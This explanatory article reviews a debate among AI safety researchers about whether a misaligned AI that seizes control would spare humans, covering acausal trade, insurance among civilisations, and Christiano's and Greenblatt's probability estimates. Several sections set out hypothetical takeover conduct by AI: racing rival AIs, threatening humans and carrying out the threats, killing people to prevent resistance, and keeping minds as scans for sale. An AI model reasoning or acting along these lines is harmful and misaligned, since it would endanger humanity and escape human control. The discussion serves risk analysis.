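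Another commenter observed that an AI that had won could also run simulations, and use them to reward young AIs for being ruthless. Matolcsi thought humans would usually offer more than such an AI would. Humans would give up ten planets to save Earth because it matters to them in particular, whereas an AI that values all planets equally would never give up ten to get one.

### Seventy-five coin flips

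Soares's most serious objection was that there might be almost no winners to make an offer. He framed it using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Each branch has a weight that corresponds to the probability of its outcome, so when an event with even odds splits a branch in two, each new branch gets half the original's weight.

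Suppose humanity would have survived only if 75 such events had all turned out in its favor. The surviving branches would have 2<sup>−75</sup> of the weight, or about one part in 38 billion trillion, and an AI that values matter in proportion to its quantity would discount the survivors' offer by the same factor. If the reachable universe contains roughly 38 billion trillion stars, survivors who offered everything they owned could get the AI to leave about one star for the humans in the other branches.

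A month's delay would lose the AI far more than one star, so a trade to preserve Earth would fail at far fewer coin flips. If the loss is one part in 60 billion, survivors who gave up everything could compensate the AI only if they were at most 35 coin flips away. If they gave up a ten-millionth of their resources, they would need at least a 6,000th of the losing branches' weight, which allows for only about 12 flips.

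Soares chose 75 because it was roughly where survivors could no longer buy a star, not as an estimate of how many flips it would take to save humanity if it is on course to fail. He guessed that would take even more. He also warned that a 20% chance of success does not mean humans survive in 20% of branches. A person can be unsure whether a large number is prime, but no coin flip will change the answer. Similarly, alignment might be so easy that humanity muddles through in nearly every branch, or so hard that it fails in nearly every one.

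Matolcsi saw no reason to count only the branches that split off today. Branches that split off 200 years ago could also contain people who made the same kind of promise while unsure whether they would succeed. He also thought the recent past was too chaotic to justify Soares's pessimism. Quantum chance affects which children are conceived, and so whether Soares himself was born. Matolcsi argued that if 50 years of such accidents could barely change humanity's odds, Soares's own work could barely change them either, and he would do more good by buying malaria nets.

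Soares agreed that a few decades are enough to produce a different population, and said his pessimism applied more to a period of years. He rejected the conclusion about his work, because he aims that work at the possible worlds where effort still makes a difference. But he thought going further back created a new difficulty, because survivors whose history split off long ago would be more numerous but would have many more lost civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

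### Insurance among strangers

Greenblatt suggested that civilisations could solve this problem by insuring one another. He imagined three planets that each face a 50% chance of an AI takeover. Before any of them knows its fate, they agree that the winners will spend up to a thousandth of their resources on saving the losers. If the risks are independent, at least one planet wins in seven cases out of eight, so each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%. If all three would win or lose together, the agreement doesn't help.

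Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a throat tumour who wants to join an insurance pool. Competent civilisations would see that humanity was a bad risk and turn it away. Greenblatt replied that people would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before they knew who would take up smoking. He also thought that even if alignment was very hard, more than one in a thousand of the civilisations that now look about as competent as ours would keep control. If one in a thousand did, and each used a thousandth of its resources for this, every lost civilisation would receive about a millionth of a universe, which is some 60,000 times what an AI would lose from a month's delay. Soares doubted that even one in a thousand would succeed, because whatever defeats humanity might defeat all the others too.

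Insurance could also fail if civilisations cheat. In the exchange on simulations and acausal trade, one participant argued that there are too many civilisations for each to simulate more than a sample of the others, which would tempt some to accept help without giving any. Another replied that if every civilisation simulated a million others, each would on average be simulated a million times, and the simulators could reward only those that kept their own commitments. The first participant also warned that every known decision theory has serious problems, so nobody can be very sure that acausal trade works.

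### Who would be buying?

Soares also argued that distant survivors couldn't tell which civilisations had really existed and died, so they would waste most of their rewards on plausible civilisations that never existed. Matolcsi answered that a young AI would be just as uncertain about which worlds were real, and offered a $100 bet on the matter. While they were working out the terms, Soares conceded that his argument was "straightforwardly incorrect". He accepted that survivors could wait for real aliens nearby to build a misaligned AI, and then reward that AI if it spared the aliens.

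But Soares thought that if the winners were going to visit real planets, they had no need to hide and pretend that the planet was a simulation. They could offer the AI a star for whatever it had kept of its makers. He therefore still thought that the scheme amounted to selling humans to local aliens. He conceded that a "not vanishingly small" share of those aliens might be honouring an agreement, but he expected many others to have strange purposes.

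A buyer who would accept brain scans gives the AI no reason to delay its expansion or keep anyone alive. Soares thinks it is fair to say that an AI that stores people's minds for sale has killed everyone. Matolcsi's offer is different because he would pay much more to have people left alive and in peace.

The dispute is now mainly about how often civilisations that would reward an AI for sparing humans keep control of their own futures, and whether a young AI would take their offers seriously. Greenblatt and Soares agreed that if anyone does offer such a reward, the motive is more likely to be kindness than a trade or insurance agreement. An AI with no kindness of its own might then spare people for the reward, but their survival would still depend on someone else caring about them.

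## If sparing humans is so cheap, why did Christiano expect most to die in half of takeovers?

Christiano's estimate of what an AI would give up by sparing humanity applies to an AI that has already won and can take its time. An AI still fighting for control may lose far more by taking care not to kill people. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he listed the ways he thought a takeover was most likely to kill people, and a very slight concern for humans would do little to prevent most of them.

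### Conflict, weakness and hostile preferences

Christiano thought the most likely cause of these deaths was conflict between powerful AIs. Suppose two evenly matched AIs each expect to end up with half of the cosmos. If both wait a month so that Earth stays habitable, each loses about one part in 60 billion of its share. But if only one waits, and its rival uses the month to win outright, the one that waited loses everything. So each has a strong reason to industrialise as fast as it can, or to seize resources that people need, even though together they gain almost nothing by hurrying.

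The AIs might agree to slow down, but such an agreement wouldn't necessarily protect humans. One commenter suggested that several AIs could divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another pointed out that colonial powers were constantly at war with one another and still conquered everyone else.

Soares didn't expect long fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive lead, which would end any conflict quickly. If Soares is right that fights would be short, the main cause of death Christiano expected becomes less likely, and people's survival depends more on the winning AI's goals.

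AIs that are only just strong enough to win could also kill a great many people. They might threaten humans to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. Killing people might also be the only reliable way to stop them from fighting back. If killing people raised an AI's chance of winning the cosmos by one percentage point, sparing them would lose it a hundredth of the cosmos on average. That is ten million times the high end of Christiano's estimate of what sparing humanity would take, which is a billionth.

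Even an AI that faced no opposition might have preferences that conflict with human survival. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to delay its expansion, or dislike humans. In a later exchange, Christiano added the case of an AI that doesn't value ten times as many resources ten times as much. Earth would still matter to such an AI, even though the rest of the universe holds far more resources.

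Christiano ranked pure indifference below all these causes because he expected an AI to have at least a tiny preference for or against human survival. His argument about tiny preferences therefore addresses only part of the danger. He later confirmed that his 50% estimate included deaths from conflict and hostile preferences, and that indifference accounted for less than half of the risk.

### Christiano's probabilities in April 2023

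On 27 April 2023, Christiano published a list of probabilities in a post called "My views on 'doom'", after some people misinterpreted a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast. In the interview, Fortune (2023) reported, he described a world that had deployed AI everywhere and come to depend on it, where people would have no defence if the systems turned on them. He said people were more likely to die this way than from an AI that "comes out of the blue and kills everyone".

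Christiano's post separated takeovers from mass deaths, though people often use "doom" for both. He did so because people could also die soon after powerful AI arrives without an AI having killed them. By powerful AI he meant AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How Christiano reached it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, plus 7% from smarter AI that those systems go on to build |
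| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, plus 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from takeover, plus 9% from deaths without a takeover, plus 15% from other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

The 50% figure comes from dividing the 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover by the 22% chance of a takeover. It matches his comment to Soares ten days earlier that the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". The table also implies that most people stay alive in more than half of the futures he considered irreversibly bad, since he put the chance of such a future at 46% and the chance of mass death at 20%.

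One reader noticed a small mismatch in the division. The 11% covers deaths within ten years of powerful AI, but the 22% has no stated deadline. If there were a further 3% chance that a takeover killed most people after those ten years, the result would be 14 divided by 22, or 64%. Christiano had said in the comments that almost all of the takeover risk fell within the ten years, which removes most of the mismatch, though people could still die long after an early takeover.

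Christiano used "most humans die" to mean that more than half of humanity would be killed. He said the probability of this was fairly close to the average share of humanity he expected to die. He didn't give a separate probability that a takeover would kill everyone, so the 50% is not his estimate of the chance of extinction. He sometimes blurred the distinction, though, and in one comment he wrote of a 50% chance that misaligned AI kills "everyone".

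All of the probabilities assume that people will try to prevent disaster. If nobody tried to avoid a takeover, Christiano would have put the chance that AI built by humans takes over at about 50% instead of 15%. He thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80–90% likely if nobody ever tried to avoid one and nothing else went wrong first. He added that it wasn't clear what "no effort" would mean, because companies have their own reasons to build products that behave well.

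Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without learning anything new. Only the 15% estimate was related to his job. He had thought about the others in passing, and he warned people even more strongly against deferring to them. Since the 50% depends on two of those estimates, it is best read as rejecting both near-certain death and near-certain survival.

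One commenter gave similar estimates, with a 24% chance of takeover and many people living reasonable lives in about half of those cases. But the commenter attributed the similarity mostly to how uninformative such numbers are, so the agreement adds little support.

### Greenblatt's lower estimates

Greenblatt gave more detailed estimates beneath Soares's post. He thought that if a misaligned AI took over, there was a 50% chance it would kill more than 99% of people. If it did, he thought there was a two in three chance it would kill everyone, which makes the chance of extinction about one in three given a takeover. He later revised the figures downwards.

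| Estimate, if AI takes over | More than half of people die | More than 99% die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, April 2023 | 50% | Not given | Not given |
| Greenblatt, at first | Not given | 50% | 33% |
| Greenblatt, revised | 40% | 20% | Not given |

Greenblatt's original figures were more pessimistic than Christiano's, because a 50% chance that more than 99% of people die means at least a 50% chance that more than half do. His revised figures are slightly more optimistic. They also put the death toll between 50% and 99% in half of the takeovers that kill most people, which would mean billions of deaths but at least 80 million survivors.

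Christiano did not count it as killing if an AI preserved everyone's brains and revived them later, or if it let people live out a normal lifespan and then let civilisation end. Counting those cases as killing would raise his figures. His hope for survival depended on trade and on AIs being slightly cooperative or nice. But he thought AIs might not consider such trades until it was too late, and that whoever controlled the future might see no reason to favour people who were already alive. He called it "totally insane" to rely on an AI's mercy, and he became less sure that a war between AIs and humans would leave many survivors.

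In the notes on fatalities that Redwood Research published in autumn 2025, Greenblatt still expected a takeover to kill a large fraction of humanity but thought literal extinction unlikely. He described the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He also thought most people's decisions shouldn't depend much on whether they expected a takeover to kill 25% of humanity or 90%.

One much more pessimistic reply to those notes estimated that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. Its author doubted that every misaligned AI would calmly compare human survival with the number of galaxies it could reach. For example, the results of a physics experiment might overturn an AI's understanding of the world and lead it to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. This is a real gap in the argument from low cost, which assumes that the AI makes the comparison and acts on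 it. But nobody knows how often a powerful AI would behave so erratically, and one that did might be less likely to take over.

### Christiano's warnings in November 2026

Christiano's recent public warnings have mostly been about how soon a takeover could happen. He began his 2026 Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells, he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped the real risk was lower because governments would intervene.

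In his interview with Patel the following week, he said that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly higher than 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

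In the lecture, Christiano said it was "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover, or shortly afterwards if humans couldn't keep their environment habitable. He had described both dangers in 2023, but this time he gave no percentage for either. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, a remark Gibbs (2026) used in the headline *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. People die of many different things, so the most likely cause can still have a probability well below 50%, and the remark doesn't mean he thought they would probably die that way.

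Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* that Christiano saw a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misaligned AI would stop people from living normally within a year, because they were dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage. This is higher than the 10% he gave Patel, perhaps because collateral damage can occur without a takeover. The estimate doesn't show how many people he would expect to die in a takeover.

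Christiano doesn't update his 50% figure from 2023 in any of these remarks. Multiplying it by one of the new takeover risks would combine two guesses made more than three years apart into a forecast he didn't make. The AIs he now fears might take over sooner and in a different way from those he had in mind in 2023, which could make deaths more or less likely.

### Is survival good news?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, worried that Christiano's argument could make people too optimistic. He asked whether an AI that might devote a trillionth of its resources to protecting weaker creatures might devote another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering or exercising power over others. He thought he might prefer, purely for his own sake, that a misaligned AI kill everyone.

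Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want, a possibility he had set aside when he defended the idea of slight kindness. He thought machine learning was much less likely than evolution to produce spite, because he couldn't see how spite would help an AI during training. Dai suggested that spite might develop when AIs train against one another, or when developers try to teach an AI a sense of justice. Christiano also doubted that misaligned AI accounted for most of the risk of futures full of suffering.

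Dai also worried that a reader who had just seen a long defence of AI kindness might take "50%" to mean that half of takeovers kill everyone and the other half produce a small utopia. Someone who expects to die of old age anyway might accept those odds rather than halt AI development indefinitely. He wondered whether "misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care" was a reasonable simplification, though he later regretted putting it that way.

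Christiano answered that the simplified message was wrong, whether or not it was alarming. He considered a 50% chance of death "practically as alarming" as a 95% chance. Dai found this puzzling, since the second risk is almost twice the first. Christiano then estimated that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying was about 70% as alarming as losing control with a 90% chance of dying. He thought this difference mattered little compared with whether people believed a takeover could happen at all.

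Christiano's reply works for someone deciding whether to take the danger seriously, since either number is far too high to ignore. It works less well for the person Dai had in mind, who is choosing between building AI and never building it. That person needs to know what life would be like for the survivors, which a probability of death doesn't measure. Another participant noted that a little kindness doesn't guarantee a pleasant life, because the AI might have other, stronger preferences about humans. Christiano agreed that not all of the 50% who survive would be spared out of kindness. In his 2026 lecture he said that even if nobody died, a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

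### Does "everyone will die" mislead the public?

Shulman raised a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and many people understood Soares to be saying the same. Shulman argued that if this claim was false, repeating it would frighten people who cared mostly about their families' survival into supporting a cause that Soares valued mainly for other reasons. He compared this to climate activists falsely saying that missing the next emissions target would soon kill all humans.

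Soares rejected the charge. He said he cared mostly about making the future of the universe wonderful, but that every plausible future he saw for humanity after such a takeover involved something he would plainly call death. He acknowledged that aliens might later restore people from stored copies, or that people might survive in some other exotic way. He didn't think he had to mention these possibilities every time, since people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end.

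Soares agreed that saying "humanity will die" would be misleading if he expected humans to live on with little technology, confined to the solar system, but he considered that outcome unlikely. He also doubted that most people, if they thought it through, would care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones.

Shulman thanked Soares for clarifying and said the remaining objections were about the facts, which seems the right thing to argue about. Soares was stating what he believed, but part of his disagreement with Christiano and Greenblatt comes from what each counts as death. He doesn't count it as survival if an AI replaces people with an improved imitation of humanity, or keeps only their brain scans to sell. People who hear only that everyone will die can't know that he includes these outcomes.

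MIRI kept extinction at the centre of its public message. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject whose co-authors include Soares and Yudkowsky, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Greenblatt thought the case for concern shouldn't depend on extinction, because a takeover would obviously be terrible even if some people survived. In another forum discussion, a participant who expected a takeover to kill billions, though probably not literally everyone, preferred the term "violent misaligned AI takeover", meaning one in which many people die or are harmed.
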